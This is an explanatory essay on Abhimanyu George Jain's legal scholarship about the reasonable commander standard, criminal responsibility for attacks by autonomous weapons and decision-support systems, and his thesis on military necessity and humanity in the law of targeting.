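# Abhimanyu George Jain on autonomous weapons and the reasonable commander standard

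## Who Jain is and the law the work concerns

Abhimanyu George Jain is an international lawyer who writes on the law of targeting, which governs whom and what a force may attack in war, and when and how. It is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how warring parties fight and protects people who are not fighting. Jain's main works on targeting are a 2021 chapter on criminal responsibility for attacks by autonomous systems, a 2023 doctoral thesis in which he argues that the law of targeting subordinates humanity to military necessity, and an article on whether a reasonable mistake about a target breaks the law. All three works concern the reasonable commander standard, under which lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

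Jain wrote the thesis at the Graduate Institute in Geneva under the international lawyer Andrew Clapham. Jain had earlier worked as a management consultant, a corporate lawyer and a consultant to the Indian government on investment arbitration, according to the Graduate Institute's profile from those years, *Abhimanyu George Jain*. During the doctorate, Jain was a research associate on LAWS & War Crimes, a project on lethal autonomous weapon systems under Paola Gaeta, who became the thesis's second reader.

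Jain then became a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation with a mandate to protect the victims of war and promote IHL. Jain's job is to help write the ICRC's commentaries on the Geneva Conventions, the four 1949 treaties that protect the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians. In an interview with the Graduate Institute, *Critical Analysis of the Law of Targeting Wins the SNIS Award 2024* (2024), Jain said that the thesis predates the post and does not necessarily reflect the ICRC's views. Jain still held the post in February 2026, when an author's note on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, carried a similar disclaimer (*Abhimanyu George Jain and Ellen Policinski*). Given these disclaimers, the ICRC's published position on autonomous weapons is not evidence of what Jain thinks. Jain is also an associate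 editor of the journal, and EJIL:Talk!'s *EJIL News!* names Jain on the committee that chose its new managing editor at the end of 2025.

### Three rules and one strike

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the modern text of the targeting rules. The United States has not ratified it. But Wright, a former legal adviser to an American general in Iraq, reports in *'Excessive' ambiguity* (2012) that the US regards most of the treaty's provisions as binding custom.

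In a hypothetical case, a commander receives reports that the enemy is keeping rockets in a grain warehouse at the edge of a town. Six people live in two houses behind it. An aircraft could bomb the warehouse that night.

Distinction is the rule that a force may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A grain warehouse is normally a civilian object. Under the two-part test that Wright sets out, it becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and its destruction would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The warehouse, unlike a tank, meets the first part only through its use, so if the enemy drives the rockets away and has no plan to bring more, it becomes a civilian object again. A villager who helps to fire the rockets also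 loses protection from attack while doing so, but in case of doubt the commander must treat a person as a civilian. Shelling the whole edge of the town in the hope of hitting the warehouse would also be unlawful, because it would be indiscriminate.

Suppose the rockets are there. The warehouse is still a lawful target despite the six neighbours, but the commander must consider proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If the bomb would probably kill all six and the warehouse holds three obsolete rockets, the attack is very hard to defend. If the warehouse holds two hundred rockets that the enemy means to fire at a city in the morning, most military lawyers would accept the attack, but there is no formula for the cases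 in between.

Lawyers also disagree about which harms count in a proportionality assessment. Henderson, in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, counts only death, injury and damage, not fear, stress or inconvenience. Henderson includes later effects if the commander should expect them, but not if they are merely possible. So if the blast would cut the power to a clinic, the commander would have to count the patients who would foreseeably die as a result.

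Precautions in attack are the steps Article 57 requires before and during a strike. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. For the warehouse, that might mean another drone flight, a smaller bomb, or a delay until the neighbours have left for work.

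Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law and individuating it. The commander collects the reports about the rockets, considers how far to trust them, decides whether stored rockets make the building a military objective, and makes sure that the aircraft will bomb this warehouse and not the similar one across the road. Sari notes that the commander must do all of this before weighing harm against advantage, because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives.

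### The reasonable commander

The Protocol's rule on proportionality does not mention a reasonable commander. The duty falls on whoever plans, decides on or carries out the attack, and Henderson stresses that the reasonable commander is the standard for judging their decision, not the person who bears the duty. A staff officer who chooses the bomb therefore has to meet the same standard as the general.

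The phrase became widely used because of a report from 2000. NATO had bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks the year before, and the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had asked a committee to decide whether any of the attacks called for a criminal investigation. The committee recommended none. On proportionality, it said that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh military advantage and civilian injury differently, and it suggested using the values of the "reasonable military commander". It gave little argument for choosing the commander's judgement.

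In 2003 the same tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops had besieged Sarajevo. The trial judges' test for proportionality was whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Their test refers to a "person" and concerns what the attacker could foresee, whereas the committee's refers to a "commander" and concerns how much weight to give the foreseeable harm. Lawyers often merge the two. The judges also applied a similar test to distinction, asking whether a reasonable person could have believed that the target was military. This extension matters for Jain, whose writings on autonomous systems mostly concern attacks on civilians rather than the weighing of incidental harm.

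Under both versions, an attack is judged by what the commander could foresee when deciding to launch it. The treaty uses the words "expected" and "anticipated", and a commander can only follow a rule using information available before the bomb falls. Suppose the enemy removed the rockets from the warehouse at dusk, two families then took shelter there, and the bomb kills nine people. On the usual understanding, those deaths do not settle whether the commander broke the law. If a drone had filmed the rockets an hour earlier and nothing suggested a change, a reasonable commander might well have gone ahead. But if a report that the warehouse was empty lay unread on the commander's desk, a reasonable commander would have read it. Similarly, a commander who bombs on a rumour has failed to verify the target, even if the bomb happens to hit two hundred rockets.

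The idea of the reasonable commander predates the phrase. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of wanton destruction in northern Norway, where German troops had devastated the land because they feared a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges thought the fear mistaken in hindsight but accepted that the danger had looked real to Rendulic. They gave honest belief more weight than the modern standard does, which also requires a commander to make sensible use of the evidence. Wright found scholars still divided over whether the test for excessive harm should follow the commander's own view, an objective standard or a mixture, and proposed a mixture.

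Two reasonable commanders can study the same evidence about the warehouse and disagree about proportionality, because there is no common unit for lives and rockets. They may also measure the advantage differently. Wright quotes American guidance that lets a commander count later gains and gains from related operations, and contrasts it with the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which counts only advantages that are substantial and relatively close. A commander who treats the warehouse as one link in a supply chain will therefore accept more civilian harm than one who counts only the rockets inside. Experts also disagree about the threshold. At a training course in 2007, Wright asked an Israeli military planner, an ICRC adviser and an American commentator what "excessive" meant, and their answers ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was "unreasonable".

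Judges have also disagreed about proportionality. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried Bosnian Croat leaders over the destruction of the Old Bridge at Mostar, a majority of the trial judges accepted that the bridge was essential to the enemy's supplies but still found the harm to civilians disproportionate. One judge dissented, and the appeal judges resolved the point without deciding on proportionality. Henderson thinks the trial majority was wrong, partly because it counted the psychological effect on the town's Muslim population.

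Commanders have less room to disagree under the principle of distinction. Whether the warehouse holds rockets is a question of fact, so if two commanders draw opposite conclusions from ambiguous footage, one of them is mistaken, even if both are reasonable.

### Breach and crime

The duties of IHL fall on belligerents, meaning states and organised armed groups. If an air force bombs the warehouse in breach of these rules, its state is responsible and owes reparation, whether or not anyone goes to prison. A war crime is the act of an individual, whom a court can try and punish. Many breaches of IHL are not crimes. For example, failing to verify a target breaches Article 57, but the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, does not list it as a war crime.

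Article 146 of the Fourth Geneva Convention requires states to enact criminal penalties for people who commit or order "grave breaches", a defined list of serious violations, and to search for suspects and prosecute or extradite them. Jain and Ellen Policinski, an ICRC colleague, discussed this duty in *Subsequent practice in the ICRC's updated Commentary on GC IV*, a February 2026 post on EJIL:Talk!, the journal's blog. They concede that prosecutions of grave breaches remain exceptional but defend the updated commentary's conclusion that the duty is still unconditional.

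To convict, a court must also establish mens rea, the guilty state of mind that the crime requires. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge unless another provision says otherwise. A person intends conduct if they mean to engage in it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The article defines knowledge in similar terms, as awareness of an existing circumstance or of a consequence that will follow in the ordinary course of events.

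In the example of the nine people in the warehouse, a commander who knew that only civilians were inside and ordered the strike anyway has committed a war crime. A commander who honestly believed the rockets were there, but only because of carelessness with the reports, did not intend to attack civilians. The state may have breached its duty to verify the target, but there is probably no crime under Article 30. The case is harder if the commander suspected that families might be inside and did not care. Lawyers call this recklessness and disagree over whether it can ever be enough for a crime, because awareness that something might happen is not obviously awareness that it will.

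The Statute's crime of disproportionate attack is also narrower than the Protocol's rule, because the expected harm must be "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" military advantage. A strike can therefore violate the Protocol without being a crime under the Statute.

The reasonable commander standard fits the law of breach better than criminal law, because Article 30 concerns what the actual defendant meant and knew. The judges in *Galić* applied a reasonable person standard in a criminal trial, but their tribunal's statute had no general provision like Article 30.

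### Weapons that choose and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense defines it in nearly the same words. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and it fires when the readings match a generalised target profile. The user does not know in advance exactly what, when or where it will strike. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and the ICRC's definition includes landmines.

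Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun used against incoming missiles, does too; Sari notes that it entered service in 1980. Like Phalanx, most present systems attack things that are military by nature, in places with few or no civilians, and usually under human supervision. The grain warehouse would be a far less suitable target for such a weapon because it is military only through its use, and the ICRC doubts that a generalised profile can capture the contextual signs needed to judge whether an object's use makes it military.

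States have not agreed on a treaty definition of autonomous weapons. In its *Rolling text* (2025), a UN group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally defined one as a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), a conference of 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, but it is still undecided whether the instrument will be binding.

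Whether a weapon is an autonomous weapon system depends on whether the commander or the weapon picks the individual target. If the commander gives a missile the warehouse's coordinates and the missile steers itself there, it is not an autonomous weapon system, however sophisticated its navigation. If the commander sends a drone to circle the district for six hours and destroy any rocket launcher it finds, the drone is an autonomous weapon system. The UN experts made a similar distinction in a United Nations transcript, which records their understanding that a particular formation that personnel have identified differs from a class of targets from which the system chooses.

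A decision-support system, by contrast, only advises. Software might review the drone footage, rank the warehouse as a probable rocket store and recommend a strike, but a person still decides whether to attack. The ICRC excludes such tools from its definition. Jain calls it deployment when a commander lets a system carry out the attack, and reliance when a commander bases an attack decision on a system's output.

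The circling drone may strike hours after the commander's decision. The ICRC holds that users must assess every possible strike before activating the system, for the whole area and period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty of verification applies to the particular object under attack, so nobody can fulfil it in full before the system has found that object. A commander using the advisory software is present at the moment of decision but may have little more information than a ranking on a screen, and a reasonable commander would have to know how much to trust that ranking.

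## Criminal responsibility for attacks by autonomous systems (2021)

A soldier who relies carelessly on an autonomous system may cause an attack on civilians without intending one. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (2021), Jain asks whether the International Criminal Court (ICC) could convict that soldier. The chapter is about software that operates on computer networks without a person directing each step, but most of the reasoning also applies to physical weapons. Jain does not discuss national courts and considers only the crimes of attacking civilians and civilian objects, which correspond to the rule of distinction. Jain says the analysis extends, with suitable changes, to other crimes committed in the conduct of hostilities, but does not work out those changes for proportionality.

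Prosecutors may be unable to prove who launched a cyber attack, and even if they can, that person may not have had the state of mind that the crime requires. Jain calls the second problem the responsibility gap. Some writers call it an accountability gap, but Jain uses "accountability" for the procedures that enforce an obligation and "responsibility" for being bound by the obligation and liable for breaking it. Better procedures would not help if there is no human whom a court could hold liable. Jain concedes that "culpability gap" would be more exact, since the missing element is a guilty mind, but keeps the broader term because criminal responsibility requires culpability.

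### The soldier with doubts

Suppose an army has a program that searches enemy networks for the computers that run air defences and destroys the equipment attached to them. A soldier releases it, and it wrecks the pumps of a civilian water plant.

If the soldier knew that the program would attack the plant and wanted it to, there is no gap, and the ICC could convict. If the program had passed every test and the soldier had no reason to expect trouble, the soldier is not culpable, and Jain sets the case aside. The difficult case is a soldier who had some reason to doubt the program but was not certain that it would hit anything civilian. This soldier may have been negligent, failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. The soldier may also have been reckless, or have culpably accepted the risk (dolus eventualis). Jain reads Article 30 of the Rome Statute as excluding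 all of these states of mind, so the ICC could not convict this soldier, and there is a gap.

Early writers on the responsibility gap imagined weapons that chose and attacked targets alone. By 2021 many writers were more interested in software that helps people decide, and Jain's distinction between deployment and reliance covers both. A court has to ask whether a soldier who deployed a system was culpable in deciding to do so, or whether a soldier who relied on its output was culpable in trusting it. People may trust software too much or too little, or receive more information than they can absorb. Jain warns against overstating such biases, which affect all human judgement and which armies can manage but never remove.

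Jain concludes that the gap is essentially the same in the two cases, though it arises in a different place in each. In a footnote, Jain mentions a further difficulty that deployment may raise. In the trial of the Congolese militia leader Bosco Ntaganda, the ICC's judges said that directing an attack means selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack. A soldier who releases a program that finds its own targets has arguably not selected the water plant. The prosecution could then fail on the conduct the crime requires, before anyone considers the soldier's state of mind.

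### Inferring intent

Jain thinks writers on the gap have overlooked how courts prove intent. Few defendants confess, and nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so judges infer intent from what the defendant did and the circumstances. The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which sets out what prosecutors must prove, expressly allows this.

Jain illustrates the reasoning with a person who stabs someone in the stomach. Any reasonable person would recognise that the wound could kill, so the court presumes that the attacker recognised it. Lawyers call this presumed knowledge constructive knowledge. The court then presumes from this knowledge that the attacker intended to kill. The attacker can rebut either presumption, but if there is no other plausible explanation, the court can convict of murder without direct evidence of the attacker's thoughts.

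International judges have reasoned in a similar way about attacks on civilians. On 5 February 1994 a shell hit the open-air Markale market in Sarajevo. In the trial of Stanislav Galić, the judges examined expert evidence at length and found, by a majority, that the shell came from territory held by Galić's corps and was aimed at the market. They dealt with the legal character of the attack much more briefly, noting that there were no military targets nearby and concluding that the attackers had intentionally or recklessly made civilians the object of attack. The appeal judges upheld the finding.

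*Galić* offers limited support for an argument about the ICC, because the Yugoslavia tribunal could convict on the basis of recklessness. Its judges did not have to decide whether the attackers meant to hit civilians or merely did not care. Jain acknowledges this difference between the two courts and cites the case mainly because the ICC has borrowed from the tribunal's approach to proof.

The two ICC trial judgments that Jain uses are more relevant. In the case of Germain Katanga, another Congolese militia leader, the judges said that they could infer an intent to attack civilians from factors such as the methods of the attack and the number and status of the victims. They also said that Article 30's requirement of awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events means virtual certainty, so that the accused finds it "nigh on impossible" to envisage that the consequence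 will not occur. In *Ntaganda*, the judges said the prosecution had to establish that a reasonable person "could not have believed" that the people attacked were fighters or were taking a direct part in hostilities. Jain reads both judgments as replacing what the accused knew with what the accused must have known.

That reading is plausible but uncertain. The *Katanga* passage is about what the accused can envisage, so it may describe a very high degree of actual awareness rather than constructive knowledge. The *Ntaganda* sentence states something the prosecution must prove, but that does not make it sufficient for a conviction. Jain also admits that the judges usually had more direct evidence of intent. Ntaganda had used a Swahili phrase, *kupiga na kuchaji*, which the court understood as an order to attack the whole Lendu community, fighters and civilians alike. Jain cites no case in which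 judges inferred intent from a soldier's misplaced trust in a machine.

### "Must have known"

In these cases, Jain argues, the reasonable person is the reasonable military commander. Lawyers already use the commander's perspective to decide whether an attack complied with the rule of distinction, and the ICC links the crime to that rule. (Jain calls the idea of the reasonable person "very contingent", a doubt that matters more in the later thesis.) A court must also choose between asking what a reasonable commander should have known and what a reasonable commander must have known. Jain says the ICC applies the second test, which is much harder for the prosecution to meet. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal were inconsistent, with the trial judges in *Galić* using "should have known" and others requiring that it was impossible for the accused not to know.

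Suppose the program strayed into civilian networks in two of its twenty trials. A reasonable commander who read the results should have known of the danger and ordered more tests, but the results would not show that the commander must have known the water plant would be hit. If the program had strayed in all twenty trials and the soldier had released it despite receiving the report, a court could presume that the soldier knew what would happen and intended it. Jain lists relevant kinds of evidence, including what was known about the system's performance and limits and what precautions the soldier took.

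Jain then considers a soldier who is 95% certain that the system will attack a civilian target. On a strict view, this soldier does not know that the attack will happen and so lacks intent, while a soldier who is completely certain has it. Jain thinks that only a "rigidly doctrinaire" idea of intent would treat the two soldiers differently, and that it would fit badly with the purposes of criminal law. In a stabbing case, nobody asks whether the attacker was certain that the wound would be fatal or only 90% confident. If judges infer the soldier's state of mind from the circumstances, they will ask what the soldier must have known, and the remaining 5% of doubt will not matter.

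This is persuasive about 95%, but it does not establish how much less certainty would be enough. Someone who is 80% certain has also taken an appalling risk with civilian lives, and Jain's only lower limit is the virtual certainty of the *Katanga* judgment. Software also differs from a knife in that a military system may keep a record of the warnings and confidence scores it displayed. That record could show that the soldier saw clear evidence of the danger, but it could also help the soldier rebut the inference by showing that the screen gave a reassuring figure.

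Jain accepts that the inference may be rebutted if the soldier did not in fact know what a reasonable commander must have known. The argument also helps only in egregious cases, because in most cases a reasonable commander could have failed to realise that civilians would be attacked. It blurs the line between intent and recklessness, since a court would treat the worst cases of recklessness or dolus eventualis as if they were intentional. Jain replies that critics made the same complaint about the Yugoslavia tribunal, and that the line was never as clear as they assume.

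Jain presents all this as a description of what courts do, and says explicitly that the chapter does not endorse it. In a footnote that borrows a joke from Umberto Eco's *Foucault's Pendulum*, Jain allows that the account may be right for the wrong reasons. This caution is justified because Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. A defence lawyer would therefore have a good argument against any judge who moved from "must have known" towards "should have known".

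### Proof and gravity

Jain makes a similar argument from practice about identifying the attacker. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and people who put a number on that standard usually choose 90% to 95%. But Jain cites research in which juries often convicted when they thought the probability of guilt was only 50% to 75%. ICC judges also disagree about whether to test each piece of evidence separately or all the evidence on a fact together, and the second method makes conviction easier. So uncertainty about who launched a cyber attack may be less of an obstacle than it seems. This half of the chapter is less comfortable, because evidence that courts convict on weak proof is mostly a reason to worry about the convictions. Jain again denies recommending a lower standard.

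Practical difficulties remain. The ICC prosecutor has since issued a policy on cyber operations. In a research paper that follows it, Chatham House (2026) urges more training for investigators, prosecutors and judges, and better facilities for storing and authenticating digital evidence. Jain suspects that politics may be a bigger barrier than proof or intent, because the armies most likely to use these systems belong to technologically advanced states whose soldiers are hard to bring to trial.

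Jain also points out that the ICC takes only grave cases, because Article 17 of the Rome Statute makes others inadmissible. To assess gravity, the court considers the scale of the crimes, how the accused committed them and the harm to victims. In one exception, the prosecutor brought charges over a single attack that killed twelve peacekeepers. But Jain expects that any prosecution over autonomous systems would involve large-scale and systematic violations, and that in those cases judges would find it easiest to say that the accused must have known.

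That makes the gap less of a problem for the ICC, but no smaller. If a soldier's recklessness with the program ruins one water plant, the ICC will probably never hear the case, and the gap will matter only if a national court does. Some national systems punish recklessness, so the outcome there could be quite different, but the chapter does not pursue the question.

### Responsibility without a criminal

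A soldier who has doubts but does not meet the "must have known" test is still not criminally responsible. Jain argues that in most such cases the proper response is to hold the belligerent responsible. The belligerent can breach IHL through its soldiers' negligence or recklessness if their error was unreasonable, so a claimant need not prove intent. The standard of proof is also lower, and the claimant has to identify only the side that launched the attack.

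Jain also argues that punishing the soldier would often be inappropriate as well as impossible. A mens rea requirement reflects a decision about how blameworthy someone must be before a court may punish them, and this soldier is not blameworthy enough. Jain thinks such attacks will more often result from poor training, flaws in the system or a mistaken official interpretation of the law than from one person's misconduct.

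Jain's example is the American strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during the NATO bombing of Yugoslavia. The attackers misidentified the building, and the checks that should have caught the error failed. The committee that reviewed the bombing campaign advised against holding the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible. Jain interprets the committee as having regarded the strike as a breach of the rule of distinction, but having declined to blame individuals because the fault lay in the targeting process.

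Drones are the other example. When the United States began to use them widely, critics alleged breaches of IHL and asked who could be prosecuted. There were no significant prosecutions, and Jain says that the dispute continued mainly as an argument about what IHL requires, with slow and incomplete progress towards reconciling drone strikes with the law. Trying a single operator would have made that person answer for a disagreement between governments about the rules. To families who lost relatives in the strikes, however, a long legal debate with hardly any trials may look like impunity.

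The argument about blame is also somewhat circular. The Rome Statute does not punish recklessness, but that reflects what its drafters agreed on and does not show that reckless soldiers deserve no punishment. Jain concedes in one footnote that the threshold is a political choice that states could have made differently, and in another that some individuals who deserve punishment will escape it. Claims against states are not an easy substitute for criminal trials, either. Jain acknowledges that lawyers turned to criminal trials partly because IHL was so hard to enforce against belligerents. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2022) likewise treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as the two central legal frameworks for autonomous weapons, and observes that participants in the policy debate have paid little attention to how either would work in practice.

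Jain's preference for belligerents' responsibility is part of a wider concern about what criminal trials do to IHL. In *Understanding Individualization*, Welsh, Akande and Rodin (2023) describe the growing importance of individuals, relative to states and other collectives, in how people fight, explain and judge wars. The book they introduce includes a chapter by Gaeta and Jain (2024), *The individualization of IHL rules through criminalization for war crimes*. According to the abstract posted in 2021, the chapter traces how rules of IHL acquired corresponding war crimes and examines the consequences for the rules. Two of those consequences, which Jain summarises in the cyber chapter, are that lawyers neglect the rules they cannot turn into crimes and often misinterpret the others. Lawyers could, for example, neglect the duty to verify a target, which has no matching crime in the Rome Statute.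 *The Shadow of Success*, published by Articles of War, similarly warns that people increasingly judge what is permissible in battle by the demanding standards of criminal liability, and so leave more conduct without legal limits.

The *Ntaganda* appeal judgment of March 2021 left judges divided over the meaning of "attack", a term that IHL had already defined. In a post about the judgment on EJIL:Talk!, Jain discussed whether crimes that refer to "attacks" require a connection to hostilities. The prosecutor had appealed over two incidents in which Ntaganda's forces, after capturing towns, looted a hospital and damaged a church. Ori Pomson, in Articles of War's *Ntaganda Appeals Chamber Judgment Divided on Meaning of "Attack"*, explains that the judges rejected this part of the appeal by four to one but did not agree on why. Judges Morrison and Hofmański held that an attack is a combat action,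 as in IHL. Judge Bossa thought that sweeping a town after its capture could still be part of hostilities, and Judge Eboe-Osuji thought that an attack need not happen during hostilities, but both considered other charges more suitable. Judge Ibáñez Carranza dissented, and would have included acts such as pillage if they were closely enough linked to the fighting. Pomson calls it an unhappy state of affairs for judges to differ so widely over the definition of a crime, and cites Jain's post on the point.

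### Digital subordinates

Many lawyers would rather extend criminal liability than leave the remaining cases to states. One way to extend it is through command responsibility, under which a commander is liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) applied this doctrine to cyber weapons in *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility*, which Jain cites as an alternative approach.

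Scharf and Bazzy (2026) go further in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, proposing that courts treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would have to "train" such a system by ensuring it was properly designed and tested, monitor it, and step in when it went wrong. The duty to discipline subordinates would apply to the humans involved. The proposal is attractive because command responsibility requires only that the commander should have known of the crimes, so a prosecutor could secure a conviction by proving negligence, even against the soldier whom Jain leaves in the gap. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a sort.

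Their second proposal relies on the outcome of the *Katanga* case. The ICC convicted Katanga as an accessory because he knowingly contributed to an attack on the village of Bogoro by a group with a common criminal purpose. Scharf and Bazzy argue that someone who knowingly uses a dangerously unreliable system could similarly be an accessory to the acts of a "digital co-perpetrator". They reject strict liability, which would allow conviction without fault. They think their approach would remove the incentive for developers and officers to remain ignorant of how their systems work.

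Both proposals are hard to apply to autonomous systems because someone has to commit the underlying crime. A commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes, but software cannot commit a crime because it has no guilty mind. Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge that these systems lack agency and intent, and cite another scholar's warning that the ICC's rule on superiors was written with human subordinates in mind. Similarly, Katanga helped a group of people who meant to attack civilians, whereas an officer who trusts faulty software may not be helping any such group. Scharf and Bazzy say courts could adapt the existing doctrines without a new treaty, but courts would have to be considerably more creative than in drawing the inference Jain describes, and the requirement to construe crimes strictly would be a serious obstacle. The two also admit that "should have known" is hard to apply to a system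 whose workings nobody can explain.

Their main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that scored Palestinians in Gaza on their similarity to known militants. According to the press reports they cite, it initially flagged as many as 37,000 men, with an error rate of up to 10%, and analysts often spent about twenty seconds on each name, mainly checking that the person was male. Jain's chapter predates these reports, but its test can be applied to Lavender. An analyst who approved one name could say that the man was probably a militant, and it would be hard to prove that a reasonable commander must have known otherwise. But a commander who approved the whole procedure could be virtually certain that some of the people on the list were civilians. Jain does not discuss whether certainty about a long series of attacks amounts to knowledge about any one of them, which a prosecutor would need to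 resolve.

If the answer is no, Jain's reasoning would make the case mainly a matter of Israel's responsibility as a belligerent, because the fault lay in the procedure. Scharf and Bazzy agree that the procedure was at fault and that punishing the analysts alone would not be enough. They conclude that prosecutors should also pursue the people who designed the system and the commanders who authorised twenty-second reviews.

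## The argument that humanity is a fig leaf in the law of targeting (2023)

Holding belligerents responsible for unlawful attacks helps civilians only if the rules on attacks protect civilians reasonably well. Jain argues in the doctoral thesis *Fig Leaf* that the rules do not. Lawyers usually describe the law of targeting as a balance between military necessity, which permits the force needed to defeat an enemy, and humanity, which limits that force to reduce suffering. Jain concludes that humanity is in fact subordinate to military necessity, and that appeals to humanity mostly help armies pursue military necessity and make that pursuit look legitimate.

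The Graduate Institute embargoed the thesis until July 2026, but Jain summarised it in an interview with the institute a few months after the defence, *Balancing military necessity and humanity in the law of targeting* (2023). In 2024 the thesis won the Swiss Network for International Studies' award for the best thesis in international studies at a Swiss university. Jain told the institute at the time that parts of the thesis were on SSRN, an online repository of research papers, and that a book was in preparation.

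### How lawyers use the two terms

Jain's thesis studies the balance between military necessity and humanity by examining the arguments that lawyers commonly use in disputes about targeting, and what an appeal to either term achieves in them. Jain rejects the more obvious method of defining the two terms and seeing how much weight the law gives each, because neither has a stable meaning. A profile from Jain's doctoral years, published by the Graduate Institute, calls them "empty signifiers", words that speakers fill with whatever content an argument needs. The approach also reflects Jain's view that people make law through politics, as they interpret and apply it, rather than finding it "out there".

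Suppose two lawyers disagree about whether an air force must warn the people living behind the grain warehouse before bombing it. One says a warning would save lives, and the other says it would give the enemy time to drive the rockets away. Someone using Jain's method would ask which kind of argument usually ends such discussions, and who has the standing to make it.

This is a good way to find habits of argument that lawyers have stopped noticing. It is weaker as proof that humanity systematically loses, because the result depends on which disputes the researcher studies. It is also unclear how the law can be skewed towards military necessity if that term has no fixed meaning. The best answer is probably that Jain's claim is about whether armies or civilians gain from the arguments, which an observer can judge without defining the terms.

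### What appeals to necessity achieve

Jain first finds that military necessity works as an epistemic privilege. Lawyers treat soldiers as the people who know what war requires, and this shields military operations from civilian scrutiny. If a general says that flying lower would get pilots shot down, a civilian lawyer is poorly placed to disagree, so military practice limits what anyone can ask for in the name of humanity.

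Jain also finds that military necessity changes the law. Armies claim that the legal doctrine of necessity allows what they would prefer to do, and existing protections erode without any change to the treaties.

According to Jain, the law also systematically favours the armed soldier over the helpless civilian. He gives no example in the interview, but Vestner's *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (2024) describes a computer model of proportionality in which preserving the attacker's own force counts towards military advantage. Under such a model, sparing the attacker's soldiers can justify more civilian deaths. Armies have good reasons to protect their troops, but the civilians put at risk have no say in the decision.

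Jain traces these problems to an idea of humanity that relies on the charity of those who wage war, when it could rely on the rights of their victims. An army can take back a concession, and its victims cannot insist on it as they could on a right.

Some of the history fits this account. Nasu, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, recalls in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* (2025) that the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 referred to limits at which the necessities of war should yield to humanity. But the states that signed it gave up only explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. That threshold let them keep artillery shells while giving up rifle ammunition they thought they could do without. Nasu also notes that the detailed rules of 1977 became practicable because weapons had become more accurate.

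Other parts of the history fit Jain's thesis less well. Nasu reports that the Nuremberg trials generally treated the bombing of civilians to force a surrender as legitimate, and that such bombing is now unlawful. That is a large change in civilians' favour. Jain could reply that armies gave up a practice they no longer valued. But if every protection counts as something armies could give up with little loss, it is hard to see what evidence would refute the thesis.

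Jain thinks the fault lies in the structure of the law, and that it is a mistake to blame weak enforcement or states that refuse stricter rules. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, objects instead to how people read the rules. In an article she discussed on the podcast of the online law journal Just Security, she wrote that people turn the rules "on their head" by citing the absence of clear violations to justify death and destruction that IHL was meant to prevent. The two may disagree less than it seems, because Jain's own premise is that interpretation makes the law, so better interpretation could also improve it.

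### Whose reasonableness?

Jain does not discuss the reasonable commander standard in the interviews or the profile, so applying the idea of epistemic privilege to it is an inference, not Jain's argument. But the standard is an obvious candidate for applying the idea, because it requires a judge to ask what a commander would have thought.

Suppose the warehouse holds forty rockets. The enemy will move them before dawn, and a smaller bomb would not destroy them, so further precautions would not help. Everyone agrees that the bomb will probably kill four of the six neighbours and that, judging by past attacks, the forty rockets would kill about four soldiers.

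The commander first considers the four soldiers, whose lives are the commander's responsibility. Destroying the rockets would also weaken an assault that the enemy is preparing and disrupt its supplies. Other officers have approved similar strikes. The commander regrets the four civilian deaths but does not think them excessive, and orders the attack.

A civilian reviewer then judges the decision, using only what the commander knew that night. The reviewer agrees that the warehouse was a military objective and accepts the forecasts. But the reviewer gives the neighbours' lives more weight, because soldiers are armed, trained and able to take shelter, while the neighbours were asleep at home. The reviewer also considers the effect on enemy supplies too speculative to be a "concrete and direct" advantage, and concludes that four deaths were excessive.

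If the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided, the reviewer has to ask whether such a commander could have approved the strike, regardless of how the reviewer would have weighed it. The evidence will come from officers, military manuals and earlier strikes. The answer is almost certainly yes, and the strike is lawful. If the test is what a reasonable person would have decided, the strike may well be unlawful on the same facts. Neither the commander nor the reviewer relied on hindsight in either case.

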